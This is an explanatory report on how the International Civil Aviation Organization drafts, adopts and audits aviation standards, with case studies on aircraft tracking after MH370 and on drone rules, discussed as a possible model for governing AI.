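# ICAO's standards reviews and safety audits as models for governing AI

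## How world aviation rules are made and who enforces them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Its 193 member states agree on common technical rules for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. ICAO manages more than 12,000 of these rules and keeps revising many of them. It also audits how well each state supervises its own airlines and airports, and publishes the scores. Governments, not ICAO, enforce the rules by writing them into national law and having national inspectors apply them. Writers on AI governance have proposed copying ICAO's methods for revising rules and auditing states. How far either method could carry over depends partly on what the law, which dates from 1944, allows ICAO to do.

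### The Chicago Convention

Towards the end of the Second World War, the US government invited other governments to Chicago to settle how international flying would work in peacetime. According to von Ziegler's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)* (2012), 52 states took part and 37 of them signed the resulting treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention. It came into force in April 1947, after 26 states had ratified it.

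Under Article 1 of the treaty, every state has "complete and exclusive" sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, scheduled international services need a state's permission to fly over or into it. The treaty does not cover military, customs and police aircraft. The governments at Chicago kept the right to shut out one another's aircraft, but common technical rules gave them a good reason to let those aircraft in.

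Article 37 is the source of those rules. It commits each state to help secure "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in regulations and procedures, and gives ICAO the job of adopting and amending standards and recommended practices (SARPs). The article lists eleven subjects, including airworthiness, crew licensing, air traffic control and accident investigation, and adds any other matter of safety, regularity or efficiency that may "appear appropriate". That last provision has proved useful. The SARPs are grouped by subject into 19 Annexes, and the newest covers how organisations manage safety, which is not on the 1944 list.

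Article 33 gives states a practical motive to follow the rules. The state where an aircraft is registered issues its certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences. Other states must accept those documents as valid, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. Without this article, an airline that flies to forty countries could face forty separate examinations of the same aircraft and pilots. If the issuing state falls behind ICAO's standards, other states no longer have to accept its documents.

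### Who sits on each body

All 193 member states belong to the Assembly, which meets at least once every three years. Each state has one vote. The Assembly elects the Council, approves the budget and examines the Council's reports, but the Council adopts the standards.

The Council is a permanent body at ICAO's headquarters in Montréal. The Assembly elects its member states and must give adequate representation to those "of chief importance in air transport", those that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, and every major region of the world. In September 2025, the ten states elected for their importance in air transport were the United States, Canada, Brazil, China, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy (ALA 2025). Article 50 bars states' representatives on the Council from taking an active part in running an international air service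 or holding a financial interest in one. Article 54 lists the Council's duties, which include adopting SARPs, considering the recommendations of its technical experts and reporting breaches of the Convention to member states.

In 2026 the legal size of ICAO's Council rose from 36 members to 40, and that of the Air Navigation Commission, its main technical body, from 19 to 21. Descriptions of ICAO written before that summer give the old figures. Ecuador ratified the two amendments to the Convention that made these changes on 12 June 2026, and ICAO announced that these were the last ratifications needed. The Assembly had to fill the new Council seats before its next ordinary meeting, so ICAO convened an extraordinary session, the 43rd, on 19 and 20 November 2026 to elect four more states. Ethiopia and Türkiye won 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to the Ethiopian foreign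 ministry's count in allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). The enlarged Council will serve until the Assembly of 2028. Russia is not among the 40 members that Thome (2026) lists in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, but a Russian nominee sits on the Commission.

The Air Navigation Commission, set up by Articles 56 and 57, is a smaller group of individual experts. Member states nominate people with "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics", and the Council appoints them. The commissioners consider changes to the Annexes and recommend them to the Council. They have handled 17 of the 19 Annexes. The amendment allows two extra members, but the Council has to appoint them, and ICAO's list of 1 October 2026 still had 19 names. Some governments share a seat. Seven Nordic and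 Baltic states jointly nominated one commissioner, and eight other European states, from Ireland to Croatia, nominated another.

Commissioners are supposed to act for international aviation as a whole, not for any state, but their independence has less legal protection than this suggests. Article 59 forbids the President of the Council, the Secretary General and ICAO's staff from taking outside instructions, but it does not mention commissioners, and under Article 63 each state pays the expenses of its own nominees. A commissioner who displeased the nominating government would presumably not be nominated again. IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a page by the international federation of air traffic controllers, lists eight industry and professional bodies that also attend as observers, including the associations of airlines, airports and pilots.

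The Commission's panels do most of the drafting. A panel is a group of specialists in one field, such as the design and operation of airports, that works on tasks the Commission assigns. The members elect their own chair and the secretariat provides a secretary, according to ICAO's *ANC Technical Panels*. The Convention provides for such technical groups, and any member state may ask for a place on them.

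The secretariat is ICAO's permanent staff, led by a Secretary General whom the Council appoints. It includes an Air Navigation Bureau, an Air Transport Bureau and regional offices. Its members are international civil servants, and in Article 59 governments promise not to try to influence their own nationals on the staff.

### How a rule takes effect without ratification

Article 90 lets the Council bring rules into effect for all member states without ratification by any parliament, an arrangement that is rare in treaties. The Council adopts an Annex by a two-thirds vote, now 27 of its 40 members, and submits it to the member states. The Annex takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of member states, now 97 of 193, register their disapproval in the meantime. A state that does nothing counts as having accepted. Amendments to an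 Annex take effect in the same way.

An amendment to the Convention itself, by contrast, needs the approval of two-thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the member states. Even then, it binds only the states that have ratified it. The two enlargements show how long this can take. ICAO's members signed both protocols on 6 October 2016, and each needed 128 ratifications. Equatorial Guinea supplied the 100th on 1 August 2024, as ICAO reported at the time, and Ecuador the 128th nearly two years later. ICAO estimates that a change to an Annex or to one of its volumes of procedures typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption or approval, including several stages of technical review. The comparison exaggerates the difference in speed a little, since few governments can have felt much urgency about adding four seats to a council. Still, ICAO could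 hardly keep 12,000 rules current if each new rule needed 128 ratifications.

### What a standard obliges a state to do

Governments accept this procedure because they can decline to follow the resulting standards. Under Article 38, a state that "finds it impracticable" to comply with a standard, or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its practice and the standard. When the Council amends an existing standard, the state has sixty days from adoption to give notice or say what it proposes to do. The Council then informs all other states. The state decides for itself whether its reasons are sufficient, and nobody has to approve the difference.

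A standard binds a state less than an ordinary treaty duty does, because the state can lawfully depart from a standard if it gives notice. It has no such option under Article 33, which requires it to recognize certificates that meet the standards. If it objects to that article, its remedy is to leave the Convention on a year's notice. A recommended practice is less binding than a standard. ICAO regards following it as desirable, and the duty of notice in Article 38 refers only to standards and procedures.

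Departing from a standard still has consequences. Suppose the Council raises the training requirement for an airline pilot's licence and one country lacks the simulators to meet it. The country files a difference, and the Council informs its neighbours. Under Article 39, the licence of any pilot who falls short of the standard must list every shortcoming. Under Article 40, that pilot may not fly internationally without permission from each state whose territory the flight enters. Article 33 no longer obliges other states to recognise the licence. The neighbours may still admit the pilot, and perhaps will if the gap is small, but they can refuse. The same articles apply to an aircraft that failed part of an airworthiness standard when its home state certified it.

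New standards do not apply to all aircraft and personnel immediately. An aircraft type is exempt from a new airworthiness standard if its manufacturer submitted the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. The drafters of 1944 evidently did not expect airlines to scrap working aircraft whenever the Council adopted a new standard. People who already hold a licence when ICAO first sets a standard for their job have up to five years before it applies to them.

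The high seas are the one place where states cannot substitute their own rules of the air, because no state is sovereign there. Article 12 makes the rules over the high seas "those established under this Convention".

A state that departs from a standard without notifying ICAO breaches Article 38. ICAO responds to a breach mostly with publicity. The Council must report infractions to the member states, and also to the Assembly if the offending state fails to act within a reasonable time. The Convention provides for no fines. The Assembly can suspend a state's vote for unpaid dues, and must do so for default in a formal dispute, but no article imposes that penalty for an unreported difference. Notification works only if states are honest about their own practice and competent enough to know what it is, and for decades ICAO had little means of checking either. Its audits, described in a later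 section, exist to check both.

### Why ICAO cannot ground an airline

ICAO cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety, according to UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The UN has stated these limits to correct news reports, which sometimes treat ICAO as a world regulator. ICAO calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" and refers complaints about airlines to national authorities. Even over a war zone, ICAO leaves it to the states that control the airspace to warn airlines and restrict flights.

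Only governments can stop an airline from flying. Its home state can withdraw its licence to operate, and any state on its route can refuse it entry. ICAO comes closest to a power of its own in the Convention's chapter on disputes. If two states disagree about the meaning or application of the Convention and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, either may ask the Council to decide, with the parties to the dispute excluded from the vote. The loser may appeal to an arbitral tribunal or to the International Court of Justice, which has replaced the Permanent Court of International Justice named in the Convention. If the Council then finds that an airline is not conforming to the final decision, Article 87 commits every member state to keep that airline out of its airspace.

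Because of this division of labour, ICAO audits states rather than companies. It examines whether the national authority has the laws, inspectors and will to find faults in its airlines and get them corrected. A company audit would examine the airline's own conduct, such as whether it maintains its aircraft properly and trains its pilots as its manuals demand. A careful airline may be based in a country whose authority barely functions, and a strong authority may not yet have caught a careless airline, so a national score does not establish whether a particular airline or flight is safe. It indicates how likely the authority is to notice a problem and act on it. An outsider who wants to know whether a company is safe needs a separate audit with access to the company itself.

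### Why writers on AI look to ICAO

Governments face some of the same difficulties with AI that they faced with aviation in 1944. The technology changes faster than states can negotiate treaties, so a procedure for updating technical rules without ratification is attractive. Few governments have the staff to examine an advanced AI system, and many have almost none, much as aviation authorities range from large agencies to a handful of officials. Outside audits of AI regulators would expose these gaps. A system built in one country can do damage in another, so each government has an interest in how well others supervise their developers. AI differs most from aviation at the border. An airline has to fly its aircraft into airspace that a foreign government controls, and a national certificate gets much of its value from that government's power to refuse entry. An AI model can arrive over the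 internet or as a file that anyone can copy, so a government that distrusts its origin has a much harder time keeping it out.

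## How a change to a standard passes the Commission and the Council

Specialists first draft the change to an ICAO standard, which may take years. The Commission, the member states and the Council then review the draft in turn. Only the review follows a fairly regular timetable. ICAO usually estimates that a change takes about two years, which is realistic for the review but leaves out most of the drafting when the subject is difficult.

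### From proposal to draft

Member states, the Assembly, the Council, the Commission, the secretariat, panels and international organisations can propose a change. Some proposals start with accidents. IFATCA (2025), an earlier report by the controllers' federation, mentions that the Commission reviewed the safety recommendations that national investigators had addressed to ICAO in 2023.

A panel cannot begin work until the Commission has approved a job card. According to IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, the card describes the problem, the steps towards solving it and a timetable. The Commission reviews the whole programme of job cards at least once a year, and ICAO publishes the programme, so manufacturers can see which rules may change and roughly when. For a simple subject, the secretariat may set up a small study group instead of a panel.

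Job cards also let the Commission restrain its panels. IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026), written by the federation's observer, describes two examples from the Commission's 2025 sessions. The commissioners wanted tighter task descriptions for the meteorology panel to stop it from going beyond its job on turbulence forecasting. The Commission's reviewers encouraged the licensing panel, which had proposed several new tasks, to concentrate on its existing ones.

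The panel then drafts until its members reach consensus. They take part as experts. An Assembly resolution in ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission* (2025) asks panels to present their reports as expert advice, so that nobody mistakes them for the views of member states. Members can therefore agree on a text that their governments have not yet endorsed.

Since January 2024, states and international organisations have also been able to submit proposals directly, building on material they already have. Fattah, in *A41 Decisions related to the standards development process*, describes this as a way to develop standards faster and save ICAO's resources. The Assembly had asked ICAO to keep its independence and stay neutral between technologies when it reviewed the route. The risk is that a government or trade association could submit a text that favours its own equipment.

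### Review and adoption

When a draft is ready, the Commission gives it a preliminary review. The commissioners normally concentrate on controversial points, and they decide whether the proposal is mature enough for governments to consider. If it is, ICAO sends a State letter to all member states and to international organisations, which normally have three months to reply. The secretariat analyses the replies. The Commission then settles the wording in a final review and reports to the Council.

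Two cases from early 2017 suggest that the Council's two-thirds vote is rarely in doubt. *Report on ICAO Council 210th session*, by Poland's civil aviation authority (ULC), records that the Council adopted one of the Commission's amendments by 35 votes to none and another by 36 to none. The Council may have been unanimous because it trusts the Commission's technical judgement, or because governments had already raised their objections in reply to the State letter. More detailed operating procedures, which ICAO publishes separately from the Annexes, need only the Commission's approval, not a vote of the full Council.

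Within two weeks of adoption, ICAO sends states an interim text known as the Green Edition. They have three months to register disapproval, and ICAO allows another month for preparation, so an amendment usually takes effect about four months after the vote. For example, the Council adopted an amendment to the Annex on air traffic services on 2 April 2025, to take effect on 4 August except for any part that a majority of states had disapproved by then (ICAO, 2025). After the effective date, ICAO publishes the final text, the Blue Edition.

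States do not have to apply the amendment until its applicability date, which usually falls in November, sometimes of the same year and sometimes much later. The delay gives regulators time to change national rules and companies time to train staff or buy equipment. ICAO asks states to report any differences between their national rules and the amended standard one month before that date. This deadline is generally later than the one in Article 38 of ICAO's treaty, which is sixty days after adoption.

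### How "about two years" fits with a five-year draft

Luciani's *Overview of the Safety and Air Navigation Work Programme* charts the procedure for ICAO's 2024 air navigation conference. It allows up to five years for drafting and another two to three years from the State letter to the Council's vote. Wennerberg's *ICAO rule making*, a set of slides from when ICAO had 189 members, divides the review into smaller steps and gives shorter times.

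| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Drafting, up to and including the preliminary review | 0 to 5 years |
| Replies to the State letter | 3 months |
| Deadline for replies to the Council's vote | about 10 months, according to Wennerberg |
| State letter to the Council's vote, as a whole | 2 to 3 years, according to Luciani |
| Council's vote to effective date | about 4 months |
| Effective date to applicability date | usually 4 months, sometimes years |

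Wennerberg's figures add up to 21 months from the State letter to the applicability date, excluding drafting. This is probably where "about two years" comes from. IFATCA uses that figure both for the time from the initial proposal to adoption and for the time from the preliminary review to applicability. The second use makes more sense. ICAO's public estimate starts from the initial proposal, so it can be right only when somebody already has a nearly finished draft or the panel works quickly.

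A package on text messages between pilots and controllers shows that the review can still be that fast. The Commission gave it a preliminary review in one session of 2025 and a final review in the next, and it was due to apply from 26 November 2026. The whole sequence was to take less than two years.

For a subject that needs the full five years of drafting, Luciani's figures imply a wait of up to eight years before the Council votes, and a further wait before the rule applies. Avoiding ratification saves ICAO time once a text is ready, but doesn't shorten the drafting.

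### What the Commission stopped and what it let through in 2025

The Commission usually holds three sessions a year. According to IFATCA, it carried out eight preliminary reviews and one final review in its 229th session, and two preliminary and three final reviews in its 230th, which ran from 13 October to 28 November 2025. One package in the 229th session combined three proposals about air traffic control, and each received a different response.

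One of these proposals would have changed the procedures and standard phrases for an aircraft that loses radio contact, to make the sequence of steps less ambiguous. A controller who cannot speak to a pilot has to predict what the pilot will do, so both need to know the same sequence. When commissioners questioned some of the procedures, the secretariat reviewed how they had been prepared and found that the panels had not completed the necessary coordination, particularly with the Flight Operations Panel. Specialists on flying had therefore not properly checked a procedure that pilots would have to carry out in an emergency. ICAO withdrew the proposal, though the new phrases may have been good.

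The proposal on air traffic flow management caused the most argument. Flow management means delaying or rerouting flights so that no airport or stretch of airspace receives more aircraft than it can handle. The proposal would have made this a mandatory service in support of air traffic control from November 2030, and would have replaced "traffic volume" with "traffic demand" in its definition. IFATCA's observer objected that these are different things. If fifty flights are due to land in an hour at an airport that can take forty, the demand is fifty. If flow managers delay ten of the flights, the volume is forty, which matches the airport's capacity. Under the new definition, managers would match demand with capacity, which confuses the traffic they start with and the traffic that results from their work.

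During the preliminary review, a small group of commissioners, with the observers for the controllers and the pilots, improved the proposal by rewriting much of it. The controllers' observer still thought the definition was wrong and had his concern entered in the minutes, but the Commission agreed to send the proposal to states. This let 193 governments consider the objection too, and IFATCA, the controllers' federation, repeated it in its reply to the State letter.

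The proposal on cold weather advanced more easily. An aircraft's altimeter works from air pressure, and in very cold air the aircraft is lower than the instrument indicates, which is dangerous near mountains. Pilots or controllers have to add a correction. After much discussion, the Commission judged the new rules on these corrections mature enough for a State letter, with November 2028 as the proposed applicability date. A member of IFATCA, the controllers' federation, had led the small working group that wrote the rules. Even so, IFATCA's reply to the State letter pointed out complications in the more specific meanings that the draft gave to "minimum safe altitude" and "minimum flight altitude".

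Other Commission decisions concerned how strict a rule should be and how soon it should apply. The meteorology panel wanted a more detailed service for reporting volcanic ash to become a standard by November 2030. The Commission recommended making it only a recommended practice by that date, which spares states that cannot provide the service from notifying a difference. It also postponed a set of drone rules from 2026 to 2030 because the rules that had to accompany them were not ready. When it reviewed the Flight Operations Panel's work on systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, there was concern that the panel, in debating when to require them, had stressed administrative burden more than safety.

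The replies to State letters had less effect. Of the three packages in final review that autumn, those on text messages and on environmental protection went forward without significant changes. In the third, comments from states delayed stricter rules on newly certified transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft to air traffic control, from January 2027 to January 2030. Three packages are a small sample, but it makes sense that most technical faults come to light before the State letter. By the time governments reply, specialists have worked on a draft for months or years, and a government knows most about when its own industry could comply.

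### What observers can do without a vote

The observer for IFATCA, the controllers' federation, cannot vote in the Commission, but he can speak, join a drafting group, have an objection recorded and work with the other observers. IFATCA also places experts on panels, where a proposal is easiest to change. Its observer chairs the panel on the safe separation of aircraft. He had meant to step down, but the President of the Commission asked him to stay until May 2026. The pilots' federation, IFALPA, places experts on panels on a larger scale. InterPilot (2016), its magazine, reported that IFALPA had a member on 15 panels.

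Influence of this kind takes time and money. The observer called his workload as panel chair unsustainable, and other commitments kept him away from the first half of the Commission's session in early 2026. IFATCA gave up its place on the panel for airport design to pay for a member of a group on wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft. A richer body has to make fewer such choices. IFATCA's budget is enough to cover its experts' travel partly because some of them cannot attend every meeting.

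Expertise does not guarantee that a proposal will succeed either. The secretariat proposed a study group to support the panels on human factors, or how people's abilities and limits affect safety. The Commission declined to back it, "much to our surprise", as the controllers' federation, IFATCA, reported in 2025. Observers sometimes brief the Council as well. IFATCA recently joined the pilots, the airlines and the manufacturers in briefing it informally on interference with satellite navigation signals. The Council had not invited the controllers to such a briefing before.

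All eight industry and professional observers represent people who make their living from aviation. Groups with other interests have to use other channels. In 2025, for instance, a federation of air crash victims' families presented a paper on accident investigation to the Assembly, which referred it to expert groups for study.

### How independent the commissioners are

ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* describes commissioners as independent, but other descriptions don't always make this clear. *ICAO and International Training*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls the American commissioner an "independent technical advisor" but introduces the post alongside the staff of the US mission to ICAO. *ICAO Appointments Strengthen US Representation* (2007), an article in the aviation trade publication AIN, called the new commissioner, a former FAA employee, the "U.S. representative".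 A journalist's label proves little about how he behaved, but his career is better evidence of the ordinary pressure on commissioners, who may know one country's rules best and may hope to work for its authority again.

The Council appoints commissioners for three years and chooses the Commission's president each year. When it reviewed the selection procedure in 2017, it considered professional qualifications, a spread of technical disciplines, broad geographical representation and equal representation of women and men. It left the procedure unchanged but noted that it could revisit the subject once the Convention allowed a larger Commission, which the Convention now does.

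Where commissioners come from still matters, even if all of them are impartial. On ICAO's October 2026 list, European governments, including Russia's, had nominated seven of the 19 commissioners, while African governments had nominated two, from Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda. A commissioner who has spent a career in a large, well-equipped authority may find it hard to judge what a proposal would require of a small one.

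The disagreements in IFATCA's report are more between professions and expert groups than between countries, as one would expect from independent commissioners. This is weak evidence, because an observer who writes for controllers has little reason to note which commissioner took which side, and few governments have strong feelings about the definition of flow management. States also have less need to pressure their nominees than it might seem, because a government that dislikes a proposal can object in its reply to the State letter, vote against it if it sits on the Council, or file a difference. These open ways to resist probably protect the commissioners' independence better than the Convention does.

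### Leaving the details to industry

ICAO leaves some technical specifications to other organisations. A 2016 Assembly resolution, which ICAO reprinted with proposed changes in a 2022 working paper, calls for broad, mature and stable standards that specify functions and performance. Supporting technical specifications are to go in separate documents as far as possible. The resolution also directs the Council to use the work of other recognised standards organisations where appropriate, provided there is an adequate process to verify and validate it. ICAO can then refer to their documents. For example, the Council might decide how many hours of cockpit sound a flight recorder must keep, and let engineers at another organisation specify how the recorder is built and tested.

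Several bodies do this more detailed work, including EUROCAE in Europe and RTCA and SAE International in the United States. The 2025 Assembly divided the work the same way when China proposed a common interface for downloading data from flight recorders. Its technical committee preferred to send the matter to an industry group, which it thought better equipped to handle how the parts should fit and work together.

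The main advantage of relying on outside documents is that an industry body can revise a specification without a vote of the Council. ICAO still keeps some technical detail in its Annexes, which therefore need more amendments. The transponder package of 2025, for example, deleted technical provisions for an obsolete radio data link, and even that required a State letter and a final review. But outside documents can be hard to obtain. In 2025 ICAO's working group on flight recorders reported that its access to EUROCAE documents it needed was restricted, and that it was losing expertise. A small national authority may well have the same trouble getting documents.

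The industry bodies also think that coordination with ICAO has become too weak. At the Assembly in September 2025, EUROCAE's director general presented a joint request from her organisation, RTCA, SAE International and ARINC IA, another industry standards body. According to EUROCAE (2025), they wanted to reactivate and strengthen the ICAO Standards Roundtable, a forum in which ICAO and the industry bodies would align their work, avoid duplication and identify gaps. Separately, the ICAO Council has asked the Commission for a roadmap of future standards, starting with aircraft and engine technologies that could serve ICAO's long-term climate goal. Both efforts respond to the risk that, when ICAO and an industry body each write part of a requirement, the part finished first will be useless until the other is ready.

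### Which steps let evidence change a rule

A rule-making procedure is adaptive if new evidence can change a rule in time to be useful. At ICAO, most opportunities for such changes come early in the process. Accident findings can prompt a proposal, specialists can test it against experience while drafting it, and reviewers can send it back after the preliminary review. In 2025 the reviewers also questioned the evidence behind advanced competency-based training, which lets a trainee get a licence by demonstrating skill without completing all the hours normally required. Pilots feared that airlines or regulators would use it to shorten training.

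Replies to State letters provide another kind of evidence, mostly about what states and companies can achieve by a given date, but they do not always provide enough. In the 2022 working paper, the United States, supported by Thailand, complained that some standards had applicability dates that were unachievable worldwide from the outset. One example was the requirement for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders. Before airlines can comply, manufacturers may have to design equipment and regulators may have to write and enforce new rules, and a delay at any point holds up the rest. ICAO can change a published date only through another amendment. The paper suggested starting with a recommended practice when more study is needed and turning it into a standard later. The Commission's decision on volcanic ash, three years after the paper, was similar.

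The last stages before a rule applies add time but hardly any evidence about whether it is sound. A majority of governments would have to object to block an amendment in the disapproval period, and all of them have already had the chance to comment on the text. The period matters for consent, because the amendment will apply to states that had no vote on the Council. Waiting for a common date in November adds no evidence either, and the Assembly's policy of amending each Annex no more than once a year can add months. These delays are justified because every amendment sends 193 authorities back to their national rules, which is why the 2016 resolution calls for "a high degree of stability". The resolution also lets the Council act without consulting states when it considers a matter urgent, so ICAO can move faster if governments will accept less consultation.

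Luciani's chart ends at the applicability date, with no later stage at which ICAO must check whether a new standard has prevented accidents, or repeal one that has not. Evidence from actual use can still reach the Commission, but somebody has to bring it and persuade others of what it means, which can be hard. For example, a recent change over the North Atlantic, made through a regional planning group, ended the need for crews to get a separate clearance to enter oceanic airspace. Monitoring then found that many crews confused two kinds of data message, and radio frequencies became so congested that some controllers, including those at Gander in Canada, went back to giving clearances by voice. The regional group blamed errors by pilots and, to a lesser extent, controllers, and recommended more education for pilots. When the Commission reviewed the group's report in late 2025, the pilots'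 and controllers' observers argued that the change had been badly introduced. The controllers are waiting for the next report.

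## Aircraft tracking and drones: a fast standard and a slow one

ICAO's Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track their aircraft over the oceans twenty months after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. ICAO has worked since 2011 on rules for drones that fly internationally, but the main operating rules will probably not apply until November 2030. Both sets of rules went through the same stages of review, so the procedure alone cannot explain the difference in speed. The loss of MH370 also led to a standard on aircraft in distress, which took more than twice as long to apply as the tracking standard.

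| | 15-minute tracking | Distress tracking | International drone operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | Spring 2014 | Spring 2014 | 2011 |
| Council adopted it | November 2015 | March 2016 | March 2024 |
| First applicability date | 8 November 2018 | 1 January 2021 | 26 November 2026 |
| Later dates | None | 1 January 2023, then 1 January 2025 | November 2028 (considered), November 2030 (recommended) |

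### Tracking every fifteen minutes

MH370 was the second airliner in five years to require a long ocean search. After an Air France Airbus crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009, searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage. In May 2014 ICAO called government and industry experts to Montréal. According to Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*, the experts came up with a combined system for tracking aircraft in normal flight, locating those in distress and recovering their flight data afterwards.

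On 3 February 2015, member states at an ICAO safety conference recommended the first part, a position report every fifteen minutes. FlightGlobal reported that the President of the Council thought an "expedited" procedure could bring it into effect that autumn. The Council voted in November, and the standard took effect in March 2016 and became applicable on 8 November 2018. It covers commercial aircraft that weigh more than about 27 tonnes at take-off and have more than 19 passenger seats, according to AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015).

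ICAO usually takes years to move from recommendation to vote, so nine months was very quick. But the Council then gave states and airlines another three years to comply, nearly two-thirds of the time between the accident and the applicability date. Most large airlines did not need that long. Some were already sending position reports voluntarily in early 2015, and by late 2018 most major airlines could meet the standard (Aviation Today, 2018). The extra time presumably helped smaller airlines and authorities.

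ICAO (2015) described the standard as "performance-based and not prescriptive". It required a result, a position every fifteen minutes, and let each airline choose how to achieve it. A prescriptive standard would have named the equipment or method, such as a certain type of satellite transmitter. Most airliners already carried satellite communications that could meet the requirement, so their owners could comply without buying anything new. If the Council had named one device, it would have had to choose among competing suppliers, and many airlines would have had to replace equipment that worked.

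ICAO could adopt the standard quickly partly because it required little. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers about 225 kilometres between reports fifteen minutes apart, which leaves a large area to search. The reports also stop if somebody switches off the equipment or it fails. MH370's transponder stopped transmitting about forty minutes after take-off, and its automatic reports also stopped. Under a fifteen-minute rule, the airline would have learned sooner that something was wrong, but the reports might not have shown where the aircraft went.

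### Distress tracking and its two postponements

The distress standard addresses both weaknesses. A new aeroplane of more than 27 tonnes must transmit its position at least once a minute when in distress, so that searchers can place the accident site within six nautical miles (about eleven kilometres). The transmission must be autonomous, so the equipment has to detect the distress itself, for example from an extreme angle or rate of descent. The Council adopted this standard in March 2016, four months after the other one, and made it applicable from January 2021.

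This time, no service the airlines already had met the requirement. Australia, supported by New Zealand and South Africa, raised the problem at the 2019 Assembly and asked ICAO to find out whether states would be ready. In its paper, Australia pointed out that compliance depended on equipment that manufacturers still had to develop, test and certify. It also complained that ICAO's technical panels and the people responsible for search and rescue had not shared enough information and might therefore interpret the same requirement differently.

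ICAO surveyed its members, and the Commission concluded that governments could not realistically enforce the date because industry was not ready. In March 2020 the Council postponed it to January 2023. Industry sources quoted by Aviation Week said Boeing and Airbus had lobbied regulators for more time to change their production lines. Neither company answered the magazine's questions about progress. Governments were also behind. A spokesman for IATA, the airlines' association, told Aviation Today's *Keeping Track of GADSS* that many states had made rules on fifteen-minute tracking but that, according to a recent survey, none had yet made rules on distress tracking. He expected the industry to be ready by 2023.

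The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2022) gives three reasons for a second postponement: all the manufacturers concerned were seriously late in fitting the equipment, the communications network that would carry the distress signals to controllers and rescuers was also late, and rescue centres and air traffic units did not have enough time left to prepare their procedures. In July 2022 the Council moved the date to 1 January 2025 and limited the requirement to aeroplanes that received their first certificate of airworthiness in 2024 or later. Aeroplanes delivered in 2023, which the previous version would have covered, no longer had to comply.

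The European Commission supported the delay because the alternative was a series of temporary exemptions followed by very expensive refitting. It expected only a limited effect on safety, since most of the aeroplanes concerned already had to report every fifteen minutes over oceans and carry two emergency transmitters. This is a fair argument about the extra risk from aeroplanes delivered during the two-year delay, but it is less reassuring about accidents like the one that prompted the standard. MH370 also carried emergency transmitters, and nobody picked up a signal from them.

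Australia, the manufacturers and the European Commission all objected over readiness, not the purpose of the standard. The survey of 2019 and 2020 was a sensible way to check readiness, but it came more than three years after the vote, and the new date that followed it was also too early.

A companion requirement, which makes flight recorder data quicker to recover after a crash, avoided the problem because of how the Council had set its date. It applies only to aircraft types whose manufacturers apply for certification in 2021 or later. A new type usually takes about five years to certify, so the first aircraft affected would appear in 2026 at the earliest. Manufacturers can design the equipment in from the start, and the 2020 postponement did not change this requirement. However, older designs can stay in production for decades without the equipment.

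ICAO has also had to correct the rules on emergency transmitters. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed for November 2026, that would restore the requirement for two independent means of locating an aeroplane, including at least one automatic emergency transmitter. Distress tracking gives rescuers an approximate position, but after an accident with survivors they also need a signal they can follow to the exact place.

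### Where performance-based standards help

Distress tracking is also a performance-based standard. ICAO specified one transmission a minute and the accuracy of the result, but did not specify the equipment. An airline industry engineering committee considered satellite communications, the position signals that aircraft already broadcast, a new type of emergency transmitter, and combinations of these. Being performance-based therefore does not explain why fifteen-minute tracking was fast. It helped in that case because airlines already had several ways to meet the requirement. When no solution exists yet, a performance-based rule lets engineers look for the best one, but they still have to develop it.

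Somebody also has to decide what counts as meeting the requirement, and the engineering committee did not publish its technical requirements until August 2019, less than a year and a half before the original applicability date. The European Union meanwhile wrote its own rule, which applies to accidents in which the aeroplane is severely damaged, while ICAO's refers to an aeroplane in distress. The European rule also sets stricter conditions on robustness and accuracy. Manufacturers wanted equipment that would satisfy both rules, which added a lot of design and certification work. The European rule leaves out aeroplanes between 27 and 45.5 tonnes with 19 seats or fewer that ICAO's covers, so the European Commission recommended that EU governments notify ICAO of a difference.

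The fifteen-minute tracking standard is also easier to check than the distress standard, because an authority can see from an airline's records whether a position arrived every fifteen minutes. A distress system is put to use only when an aircraft is about to crash, so the authority has to judge the design and test results beforehand. Many small authorities lack the expertise to do that. A prescriptive rule that named a device would be easier for them, because an inspector could check whether it was on board, but it would also keep airlines on that device after engineers had found a better one.

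### Why the drone rules depend on each other

The drone rules concern remotely piloted aircraft, which a pilot on the ground flies over a radio or satellite link. They mainly cover aircraft that will share controlled airspace and airports with airliners, not small camera drones. An airliner's crew can look out of the window, talk to a controller and act immediately. For remotely piloted aircraft, ICAO has to replace each of these abilities with a technical system and a procedure, and fit these systems and procedures into rules written for aircraft with a pilot on board.

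ICAO's panel for remotely piloted aircraft divided the work into four packages. One is Part IV of the Annex on aircraft operations, which sets out what an operator must do to obtain a certificate for international flights. The others cover air traffic management, the control link, and "detect and avoid", the equipment that detects other aircraft and helps the remote pilot keep clear of them. Coordinating Part IV alone involved about fifteen ICAO panels and other expert groups over eight rounds, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*.

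The last two packages are especially hard to separate. The detect-and-avoid system alerts the pilot on the ground, who sends back an instruction to turn. If a drone and another aircraft are closing at 900 kilometres an hour, and the alert and the instruction together spend two seconds on the link, the aircraft come half a kilometre closer. Engineers cannot decide how early the system must detect traffic until they know how slow or unreliable the link may be.

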